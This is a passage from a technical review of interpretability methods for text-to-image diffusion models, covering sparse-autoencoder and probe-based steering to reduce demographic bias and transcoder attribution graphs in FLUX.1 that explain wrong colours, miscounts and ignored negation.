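3. It adds up these contributions over 1,000 generated images and all denoising steps, and selects the features with the highest totals. The P2 tests used 30.
4. During generation, it steers the selected features by multiplying their strengths by a factor $\beta$.

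The contribution of feature $i$ on one image is

$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $s$ holds the features' strengths on that image, $s'$ holds baseline strengths (all zero for P2), and $F$ is the classifier's probability for the group. The integral averages the gradient on the way from the baseline to the actual strengths. If a feature has strength 4, a baseline of 0 and an average gradient of 0.05, it contributes 0.2 to the predicted probability of "male". This is its effect on a classifier that reads the bottleneck, which may differ from its effect on the finished picture.

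To balance the output, DiffLens picks one group at random for each batch of images, with equal probability, and amplifies that group's features. The factor is 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "black". The even proportions come largely from this added random choice, and the model's own link between doctors and men remains in place. Balancing the output this way shows that the features can control gender, but not that they caused the original skew.

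| Model | Attribute | FD before | FD after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (no prompt) | Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 33.38 | 31.93 |
| P2 (no prompt) | Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 33.38 | 31.71 |
| P2 (no prompt) | Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 33.38 | 33.47 |
| Stable Diffusion | Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 120.06 | 112.83 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 120.06 | 99.17 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 120.06 | 119.86 |

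The Stable Diffusion figures are averages over doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images each. The improvement for gender is roughly equivalent to going from 90% of images showing the more common gender to 53%. Race improved much less, and two rival methods reached 0.175 and 0.198. Image quality did not worsen as measured by FID, but FID compares the images with a varied collection of real faces, so a wider range of faces can improve the score even if no single face looks better.

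A further test on P2 supports using learned features. When Shi, Li and colleagues applied the same attribution to the bottleneck's individual neurons, FD for gender fell to 0.072, but FID worsened to 41.68. When they instead chose the most active learned features, FD rose to 0.303, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) work with neurons directly in *Mitigating Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*. They trace relevance backwards through the network to find neurons related to stereotypes, then reduce those neurons' activity. They report less stereotyping without a loss of image quality.

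### Gender directions in the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, intervene before the image generator receives the prompt. Their method, SAE Debias, uses a k-sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of the CLIP text encoder. They trained the autoencoder on 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 professions, each labelled with a gender inferred from pronouns.

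For each profession $P$, they averaged the features' strengths over the men's biographies and over the women's, and took the difference:

$$\Delta^{(P)} = \mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}} - \mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}, \qquad z' = z + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(\gamma\,\Delta^{(P)}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the text vector for the job word, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the autoencoder's decoder, and $\gamma$ is a small negative number. For a profession outside the 28, the method mixes the stored directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new word.

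Wu and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Their autoencoders had 32 times as many features as input coordinates for the 1.x models, 48 times for 2.1 and 64 times for XL. They call the method model-agnostic. The same procedure can be used on different models, but each different text encoder needs its own trained autoencoder, and the directions found for one encoder don't carry over to another.

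To measure the skew, they generated ten images for each of 83 professions and averaged the share showing the more common gender. SAE Debias lowered this average from 85.18% to 83.49% in version 1.4. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a model that chose each image's gender at random with equal odds would score about 62%, because ten images seldom split evenly. The reduction was only about 7% of the gap between the original model's score and that 62%.

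The effect may be small partly because $\gamma$ is negative in the formula, so the change always moves the text vector away from the male average and towards the female one. That should help with "plumber", but it would strengthen the existing skew for "nurse".

In Stable Diffusion XL, the skew fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score, which is higher for clear and varied images, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. The score barely changed in the other models. XL has a second text encoder, which Wu and colleagues did not alter, so some of the association may have reached the image generator through it.

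### Finding where the model settles an open choice

Zaleska and colleagues argue that comparing "a photo of a male doctor" with "a photo of a female doctor", a natural way to trace gender, hides the mechanism that determines gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. Once the prompt contains "female", cross-attention carries that word into the image, and the comparison finds the layers that respond to it. "A photo of a doctor" contains no such word. In Stable Diffusion, its text vectors are also identical for every seed, so when one seed gives a man and another a woman, the difference has to start in the noise.

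Zaleska and colleagues therefore generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each image. For every layer and denoising step, they averaged the activity over all image positions and trained a linear probe to predict the label. The probes were more accurate on activity after self-attention, which lets image positions exchange information, than on activity after cross-attention. Accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net.

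*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* suggests that the noise contains scattered cues, such as hints of long hair in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person. The paper's conference abstract calls the layers "causally responsible" for the choice. Another version claims only that they have the "highest attribute separability", which is the most a probe can support.

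Steering gives more direct evidence. After the first 15 denoising steps, Zaleska and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activity of two to four self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

$H$ is the layer's activity, $w$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. As in DiffLens, each batch moves towards a randomly chosen group. FD fell to 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race. DiffLens did better on gender and age, but worse on race.

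In a separate comparison, steering after self-attention lowered FD for gender to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention in the same blocks lowered it only to 0.365. Fine-tuning the self-attention layers worked better than fine-tuning the cross-attention layers for gender, but worse for age and race.

The best test of location used Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "a photo of the USA president". Zaleska and colleagues tried to turn 100 images into pictures of Barack Obama:

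| Self-attention layers steered | Pictures of Obama | Similarity to the original images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers clearly matter more than random ones, but the random layers still produced Obama about half the time. The choice seems easier to change in some layers but not confined to them.

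The claim that open and specified choices use different mechanisms has weaker support. Probes could tell activity under "a photo of a person" from activity under "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, and from activity under "a photo of a woman" with 71%, where guessing gives 50%. But activity should differ somewhat between prompts even if the same mechanism produces the gender. Probes trained on prompts that named the gender steered as well as those trained on prompts that left it open, with an FD of 0.087 compared with 0.089, although they changed the images more. The headline result for gender matches the figures for the probes trained on prompts that named it. A prompt that names the gender may therefore reveal a direction that controls an open choice, even if it is a poor guide to where the model makes that choice.

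### How the three locations fit together

DiffLens and the self-attention study mostly agree about location. The middle block that DiffLens reads contains one of the self-attention layers that Zaleska and colleagues steer for every group, and most of their other layers come shortly after it. *BiasMap* (2025) finds the least entanglement between professions and gender in the U-Net's intermediate blocks, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies. *BiasMap* measures how far the attention maps for the two concepts overlap in the picture, and a layer can separate men from women without that overlap.

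The text encoder can set the odds of a man or a woman, but not which one appears in a particular picture. If "doctor" pushes every image towards a man by the same amount, a probe that compares pictures of men and women won't detect that push, because it is present in both. Zaleska and colleagues may therefore have found where the model determines the gender in each image, but not why 85 images in 100 show the same gender.

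Other studies suggest that the text does affect how often each gender appears. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that neutral prompts lie closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones, both in the text vectors and during denoising. *LightFair* (2025) compared the text vectors for 80 occupations with CLIP's vectors for images of men and women. Occupations with more unequal distances to the two tended to produce more skewed images. For six occupations, the imbalance was larger in the images than in the text, which *LightFair* takes as evidence that the generator amplifies it. This comparison is uncertain because distances between text vectors and distances between image vectors may not be on the same scale.

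The evidence for Stable Diffusion's U-Net fits an account in which the text makes one gender more likely, the noise supplies cues that vary by seed, and layers around the middle of the network then turn both into a particular person. Nobody has yet tested this whole account in one model by changing the text and the image activity separately and together.

Diffusion transformers don't divide into stages so neatly, because their text vectors change along with the image. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 by copying one layer's image activity between runs whose prompts named different genders or races. In FLUX.1-dev, copying had the largest effects at four of the 57 layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors for a neutral prompt moved towards those for the stereotyped prompt early in the process. Steering only the image activity moved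 them the other way, so the emerging picture evidently influences the text vectors.

Their results also suggest that the choice of layers accounts for only part of the improvement. Gender balance was scored from 0, when only one gender appears, to 1, when the shares are equal. Steering the selected layers of Stable Diffusion 3 raised the score from 0.113 to 0.597. Steering random layers raised it to 0.430, about two-thirds of that improvement.

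### Side effects

Gender involves several visual properties, so changing it tends to change other things. The features DiffLens selected include short hair, moustaches and a sideways pose, which is also linked to age. Amplifying these features may produce more men by adding men who look stereotypical. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found a similar overlap in CLIP's image encoder, where changing features selected for age also reduced a measure of gender bias from 10.6 to 9.2. Deleting weights can do more damage, as when ConceptPrune's gender deletions removed the whole person.

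Stronger correction doesn't always improve balance. When Chen and colleagues increased the steering strength in Stable Diffusion 3 to balance gender and race at the same time, their fairness score fell from 0.494 to 0.336, and image quality also fell. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, an older method, Prompt Debias, overcorrected almost completely. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it produced the wrong gender for 99.64% of prompts that asked for a woman. For neutral prompts, nearly all the images of a given profession showed the same gender.

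A correction meant for prompts that leave a choice such as gender open can also interfere with prompts that specify it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL always drew the requested gender before their intervention but sometimes failed to afterwards. Historical scenes cause a similar problem, because the setting can imply who should appear even when the prompt doesn't. Chen and colleagues mention that Google paused Gemini's generation of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate pictures. They intend their own method for stereotype-prone prompts that leave the attribute open, so a developer would still need a way to recognise those prompts.

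Even when every picture shows the requested gender, the model may treat men and women differently. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared images of men and women in the same job, generated from the same seed. The man did the work while the woman posed for the camera. A set with equal numbers of men and women would still get a perfect FD score.

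## Wrong colours, wrong counts and ignored negation

A prompt for "a white stop sign" specifies the colour, so a red sign is an error with any seed. Explaining the error requires knowing how "white" and "stop sign" each affect the colour of the picture, and why one affects it more. Mazur and colleagues studied this in FLUX.1 [schnell], the fast version of FLUX.1, by mapping how learned features influence one another. They also applied the method to colours that spread to the wrong object, wrong counts and ignored negation.

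### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity at one point in the network. It doesn't show how a feature before a feed-forward layer affects a feature after it, because each feature combines very many neurons and the layer applies a nonlinear function to every one of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this problem in language models. They used transcoders, networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features:

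$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i z_i f_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The strengths $z_i$ and directions $f_i$ work as in a sparse autoencoder, but $\hat{y}$ is the layer's predicted output. The vector $\tilde{x}$ is the layer's input after Mazur and colleagues rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the denoising step. This adjustment made little difference in the image stream, but without it one text-stream transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same accuracy.

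Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each of the two streams in the first 16 of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and works on vectors of 3,072 numbers. The text-stream transcoders failed to explain at most about 1% of the variance in their layers' output, and the image-stream ones failed to explain between 4% and 30%. When transcoders replaced all 32 layers at once, the pictures kept their composition but differed in textures and small objects.

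### Contributions to one feature

Attention and normalization are nonlinear too, so transcoders alone don't make the whole network easy to trace. Mazur and colleagues adapted a solution for language models from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research articles. They run FLUX.1 on one prompt and seed, record its activity at one denoising step, and build a frozen copy of the network for that step:

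- Attention weights keep their recorded values, so attention only passes on fixed weighted averages of the value vectors.
- Normalization divides by the recorded amounts.
- Each feed-forward layer gives way to its transcoder plus a constant error term, which makes up for whatever the transcoder got wrong on this run.

On the recorded run, the copy matches the original apart from rounding. Its advantage is that features now affect later features linearly. The input $h^*$ to a chosen target feature, before ReLU, is a sum of separate contributions:

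$$h^* = b^* + \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = z_i\,(g_i \odot m_i)^{T} f_i$$

- $A_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ at one position in the image or text.
- $m_i$ contains the factors by which FLUX.1 scales the output of that feature's layer, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
- $g_i$ is the gradient of $h^*$ with respect to the activity that enters the next block at that position.
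- $b^*$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the input.

The full sum also includes the error terms and the two inputs to the first block, which are the text vectors and the noisy latent.

Suppose the target is a feature that is active on red regions, and the prompt is "a white stop sign". With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution |
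|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "stop sign" | 10 | +0.6 | +6 |
| Feature for "white" | 8 | −0.25 | −2 |
| All other sources | | | +1 |
| Constant | | | −1 |
| Total | | | +4 |

The total is positive, so the red feature is active with a strength of 4. Without "white" it would have been 6, so the word weakens the feature but doesn't switch it off. Doubling the strength of the "white" feature would still leave a total of 2. Switching off the "stop sign" feature would lower the total to −2 and make the red feature inactive.

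The sum leaves out any effect "white" might have on which tokens the image positions attend to, because the frozen copy holds the attention weights fixed and can't trace them to features.

### Building and pruning the graph

Each source in the table has sources of its own. An attribution graph extends the calculation backwards through the network, with features as nodes and contributions as connections. Computing every connection would take far too long, so Mazur and colleagues build the graph selectively:

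1. Compute all contributions to the target and discard those smaller than 0.001.
2. Estimate how much each source feature influences the target, directly or through other features, and compute the contributions to the 50 most influential ones.
3. Repeat step 2 until the graph covers the sources of about 1,000 features. Combine the remaining features into additional error terms.
4. Add up each feature's contributions over all positions, so that it appears only once.
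5. In each stream, keep the most influential features that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the connections that account for 98% of what remains.

To estimate influence, they first convert the contributions to each feature $j$ into shares:

$$N_{ij} = \frac{|A_{i\to j}|}{\sum_k |A_{k\to j}|}, \qquad B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

$N$ contains the direct shares, $N^2$ covers paths with two connections, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, the absolute contributions to the red feature add up to 9, so "stop sign" has a share of 6/9. If a feature for "traffic" supplied half of the input to "stop sign", its influence on red through that path would be 1/2 × 6/9, or one third. Because the shares use absolute values, a feature that counteracts red can rank as high as one that supports it.

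For targets in the image stream, the median graph shrank from about 10,400 nodes and 1.4 million connections to 310 nodes and about 16,300 connections. Researchers then group related features by hand and form a hypothesis about what each group does.

A graph that is accurate for the frozen copy may still be wrong about FLUX.1 itself. To check this, Mazur and colleagues switched off 30 influential features from each of 86 graphs, one at a time, in the original model. They compared each feature's effect on the other 29 with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs with image-stream targets and 0.55 for those with text-stream targets. A similar test in a language model had given 0.72.

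The graphs are also incomplete, especially for image-stream targets. Features accounted for 84% of the target's input above the constant in graphs with text-stream targets, but only 46% in graphs with image-stream targets, where error terms made up 30%. The feature for red regions belongs to the image stream, so a graph of what activates it probably omits about half of the causes.

### How the cases were chosen and judged

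Mazur and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 of the transcoders' 1.6 million features for promising ones. They also compared prompts that differ in one respect, such as "with" and "without" a cat. For each case, they used a graph to choose features, then steered them in the original model. The cases were hand-picked, so they show that the method can lead to effective interventions, but not how often it would for a failure chosen in advance. Mazur and colleagues have released the trained transcoders, so others can test the method on such failures.

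The labelling was more rigorous. Annotators labelled 4,099 pairs of original and altered images in ten experiments, without knowing which features had changed. Three people labelled five of the experiments and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.80. A single annotator labelled the other five, which include all the tests of colour priors, colour leakage, counting and negation.

As a check, a vision-language model, Qwen3.6, labelled the same images. Its labels matched the single annotator's on 88% of the images for colour priors, 81% for leakage, 72% for counting and 99.7% for negation. The findings therefore have support beyond one person's judgement, though some of the exact rates remain uncertain.

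### Colour priors

A colour prior is a model's tendency to give an object its usual colour regardless of the prompt. It affects many kinds of object. *GenColorBench* (2025) reports that text-to-image models often confuse what an object is with the colours they have memorized for it.

The graphs of FLUX.1's red feature in block 10 contain three kinds of text-stream source: features for the word "red", for nearby colours such as orange and purple, and for typically red things such as tomatoes. For "a white stop sign", the "stop sign" features contribute positively to the red feature and the "white" features contribute negatively, as in the invented table.

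Mazur and colleagues tested this explanation on eight prompts with 30 seeds each, including a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. They suppressed the red feature by multiplying its strength by −80, and in some runs did the same to three companion features from the text stream. The requested colour appeared in 36.2% of images without suppression, 56.2% with the red feature suppressed, and 82.1% when three companions chosen from the attribution graph were suppressed as well.

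Mazur and colleagues also tried a simpler way of choosing companions, picking three features that tended to be active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The requested colour then appeared in 76.7% of images, not significantly less than with the graph's choice. On this model, the graph's main benefit was to reduce damage. Its choice destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the simpler method.

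Most of the remaining damage comes from the blue strawberry prompt, where the intervention destroyed the strawberry on all 30 seeds, or 12.5% of the 240 images. On the other seven prompts, the requested colour appeared about 94% of the time. Perhaps the features that make a strawberry red also help make it recognisable, while a stop sign keeps its octagonal shape and lettering in any colour. In that case, suppressing whole features could not correct the strawberry's colour without harming the strawberry itself.

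The test is also stronger evidence that the feature can control colour than that it caused the original failure. Multiplying a feature by −80 turns its push towards red into a push 80 times as strong in the opposite direction. Setting the feature to zero would only remove the push, which would better test whether the failure depended on it. None of the ten blind experiments checked whether an ordinary stop sign or a fire engine stays red under the same change.

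Mazur and colleagues repeated the comparison on FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using new transcoders for each model. Qwen3.6 labelled all the images. The table includes only images labelled red before the intervention. Each cell gives the share with the requested colour, then the share in which the object was destroyed.

| Features suppressed | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD3.5 Medium |
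|---|---|---|---|
| Red feature only | 22% / 0% | 19% / 2% | 22% / 0% |
| Plus three active on the prompt's words | 52% / 0% | 19% / 42% | 36% / 1% |
| Plus three more active than on a neutral prompt | 17% / 82% | 23% / 77% | 24% / 64% |
| Plus three active together with red | 72% / 18% | 63% / 31% | 41% / 58% |
| Plus three from the graph | 79% / 14% | 82% / 7% | 66% / 33% |

Suppressing the features selected using the graph had the highest success rate on every model, with a larger lead on the two new ones. Suppressing the same number of features chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt mostly ruined the object, so the number of features doesn't explain the success. In SD3.5, however, suppressing the graph-selected features still destroyed a third of the objects. Qwen3.6 also accepts partly recoloured objects more readily than the human annotator. It judged 53.8% of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s unaltered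 images to have the requested colour, compared with the annotator's 36.2%.

An experiment on a red apple suggests why strengthening the requested colour may not be enough. Suppressing the red features turned the apple green, another natural colour for apples, while amplifying the blue features had no visible effect. Doing both produced a blue apple on 60% of seeds.

### Colour leakage

In colour leakage, a colour in the prompt spreads to the wrong object. For "a red apple and a blue cup", Mazur and colleagues traced the image-stream feature for blue. Most sources in its graph were blue, but a few were text-stream features for red, which contributed 10 to 100 times less than the largest sources.

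Mazur and colleagues suspected that these small contributions cause leakage, so they amplified the red features 30-fold on 16 prompts with five seeds each. The blue object turned red in 25% of images. In 62.5%, the surroundings turned red instead. They attribute this to differences between seeds, since the red features appear in the graph for the blue object only for some seeds.

This is weak evidence about the cause of ordinary leakage, because making features for red 30 times stronger would probably turn something red whether or not they normally cause leakage. A more informative test would start with images in which the cup came out red without intervention, switch these features off, and check whether the cup turns blue.

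### A baseball bat without baseball

For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", concept features are active on the words "baseball bat". Context features are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Mazur and colleagues selected the context features because they strongly influence the concept feature in the graph.

Suppressing the two groups of features had different effects on 48 images. Suppressing the context features left what annotators saw as a bat-shaped object no longer recognisable as a bat, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the concept features did this in 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object (45.8%, compared with 6.3% for context features). Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in only one image.

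The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who judges whether an object is still a bat. Qwen3.6 classified only 37.5% of the images as keeping the shape but losing the identity, because it labelled nearly half of the objects that annotators considered stick-like as clear bats. That rate is still higher than the one for the concept features, so the groups still differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

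Context features can also change which meaning of a word the model draws. Given "a bat", FLUX.1 drew the animal on all five seeds that Mazur and colleagues first tried, although its graph also contained baseball features with positive contributions. When they amplified the baseball context features 30-fold on ten such prompts, 33% of the images showed a baseball scene. Amplifying them 100-fold raised this to 70%.

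### A dog feature that suppresses cats

Some features mainly counteract others. Mazur and colleagues found a text-stream feature that is most active on the word "dog" and makes negative contributions to many features for cats. They call it a suppressor, and tested it on 12 prompts with three seeds each:

| Prompts | Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | Cat disappears in 88.9% of images |
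| Dog | Dog features | Cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | Suppressor | Cat appears in 0% |
| Dog | Both | Cat appears in 36.1% |

Neither removing the dog nor changing the suppressor produces a cat on its own. Doing both produces one in about a third of images, even though the features received smaller multipliers in that run. Mazur and colleagues conclude that FLUX.1 suppresses cat features when the prompt mentions a dog.

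The negative contributions in the graph support this, but the steering result has another possible explanation. The combined run multiplied the suppressor's strength by −30. If the suppressor normally lowers the activity of cat features, it would now raise their activity with 30 times the force. The cat may therefore appear because the change pushes the model strongly towards cats, rather than because it removes the suppression. Setting the suppressor to zero while suppressing the dog features would distinguish between these explanations.

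### Positions and reflections

The same approach can move objects. For a prompt such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", the graph of the image feature for red includes a text-stream feature for "left" or "right", depending on where the prompt places the red object. Reversing the "left" feature and amplifying the "right" one, both by a factor of 10, moved the red object to the right in 85% of 80 images. Reversing only the "left" feature by the same factor did so in 39%.

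This method works only within a narrow range of strengths. A factor of 3 left the composition unchanged in 98.8% of images, while a factor of 30 degraded 59 of the 80 images beyond recognition. Factors of 30 or 80 did less damage with other features, so a researcher has to find a usable strength for each feature.

Graphs can also help find a feature that works better for the same purpose. One feature in block 12 responds to reflections in water and mirrors, and the strongest source in its graph was a similar feature in block 11. When suppressing the block 11 feature removed a reflection, the reflecting surface stayed intact 86.4% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the block 12 feature. The annotations for this experiment are less certain, because Qwen3.6 classified the reflection as gone in only 16 of 85 images for the block 11 feature, while the annotator counted 44.

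### Counting: order and exact number

To study counting, Mazur and colleagues compared prompts for one, three and five red apples. An image-stream feature for several objects was about five times as active for three apples as for one, but hardly more active for five than for three. In the text stream, the graph for three apples contained mainly a feature for "three", while the graph for five contained features for every number from two to eight, as well as "several".

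They suspected that this mixture causes miscounting and amplified the features for single numbers 30-fold. They used 16 prompts for images of five objects and ran each prompt with five seeds.

| Amplified number | Average number of objects | Difference from the amplified number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.31 | – |
| Three | 4.33 | +1.33 |
| Four | 5.49 | +1.49 |
| Five | 6.44 | +1.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 | +1.05 |

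Amplifying the features for a larger number always produced more objects, so the features carry information about order. But amplifying those for "five" moved the average count away from five. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model reliably represents more and fewer but does not represent particular numbers precisely.

The averages do not fully support the second half of that conclusion. They all exceed the amplified number by a similar amount, between 1.05 and 1.49 objects, so the features might specify distinct numbers while the amplification adds about one extra object. Averages also don't show how the counts are distributed. An average of 6.44 could come from images that all show six or seven objects or from a mixture of five and ten. The share of images with each count would be a better test of exactness.

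Other experiments support the first half. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, changed only the number in the prompt and kept the starting noise fixed. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed, depending on the model. The rate for FLUX.1 [dev] was 90%, but it fell to 47%, about chance level, for requests between 12 and 25. When asked for 30 objects, the model typically drew one or two.

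Counting may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the text. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on images with exactly known counts from 1 to 50. The models' exact-count accuracy stayed below 23%, even with 500,000 training images. A given starting noise tended to produce a particular count whatever the prompt requested, and arranging the noise to suggest the right number of objects raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%. The researchers think the models have no effective way to tie a number word to separate places in the picture.

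Yue and Vance found a looser link between noise and count in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When the prompt asked for more than ten objects, changing the requested number kept the layout but changed the count about as much as a new seed would, and in no consistent direction. When they started from a noisy grid of the right number of objects, 59% of images had the requested number by human count, compared with 4% when only the prompt contained it. A sharper feature for "five" might help FLUX.1 with small numbers, but for large ones the image generator seems to need information about where to put the objects.

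### The cat that stays in the room

For the prompt "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found a text-stream feature that is active on both "without" and "empty". Its sources include features for "abandoned" and "no". The researchers amplified these emptiness features 30-fold on 16 negated prompts, with five seeds each.

| Change | Images without a cat |
|---|---|
| None | 8.75% |
| Emptiness features amplified | 12.5% |
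| Cat features suppressed | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

Amplifying the emptiness features removed the cat from three more images out of 80 than usual, which could easily be chance. On prompts for a room with a cat, the same change removed it from only one image in 80. Suppressing the features for "cat" always removed the cat, whether or not the emptiness features were amplified.

Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that the information doesn't reach the image stream. This agrees with results from Huang and colleagues, whose probes could usually detect negation in the text vectors even though the generators ignored it. Mentioning an unwanted thing can even be counterproductive. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX.1 [dev]'s score for leaving out an unwanted thing fell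 from 14.38 to 3.88 when "without" and the thing's name were added to the prompts.

However, the emptiness features may not represent negation. A feature that responds to "empty", "abandoned" and "without" could represent deserted places, and amplifying it might then make a room look barer without affecting the cat. To represent "without a cat", the model has to connect the negation to the cat. It might do this through changes in attention, which the frozen copy can't trace to features. The experiment therefore shows that these features have little effect on the cat, but it doesn't rule out that the model fails to form a usable representation of "no cat".

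Square wheels are harder to draw because they rarely appear in the training images. A text-stream feature for roundness was much weaker for "a bicycle with square wheels" than for round wheels, so the text stream represented the difference, but the model still drew round wheels. Mazur and colleagues tried suppressing the roundness features, amplifying features for angular shapes in either stream, and doing both at once in the image stream. None of these changes produced square wheels in a test with 80 images per condition. Amplifying the angular features in the image stream came closest, producing square outlines around round wheels.

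### When the text loses its influence

Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text's influence may fade too soon to overcome such strong visual tendencies. They built graphs for 20 image-stream features at each of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s four denoising steps and measured how much of the total contribution came from the text stream. Its share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 28.6%, 11.1% and 5.4% at the next three. This matches the earlier finding that suppressing text-stream features for a cat works in the first two steps but not in the last two.

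FLUX.1 [dev], which takes 50 steps, showed almost the same change at comparable noise levels, from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share fell only from 91.5% to 36.1%. About half of the total contribution at this model's first step came from the text vectors without passing through any learned features. Its graphs also predicted the effects of switching off features less well, with a median rank correlation of 0.57.

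The text can still matter to the picture when its share falls, because whatever it has already added to the latent appears in the graph at later steps as a contribution from the image. The decline alone can't explain ignored negation. "Without" and "cat" enter the same text stream at the same time, and the text's influence is greatest at the first step for both, yet only "cat" has much effect on the picture.
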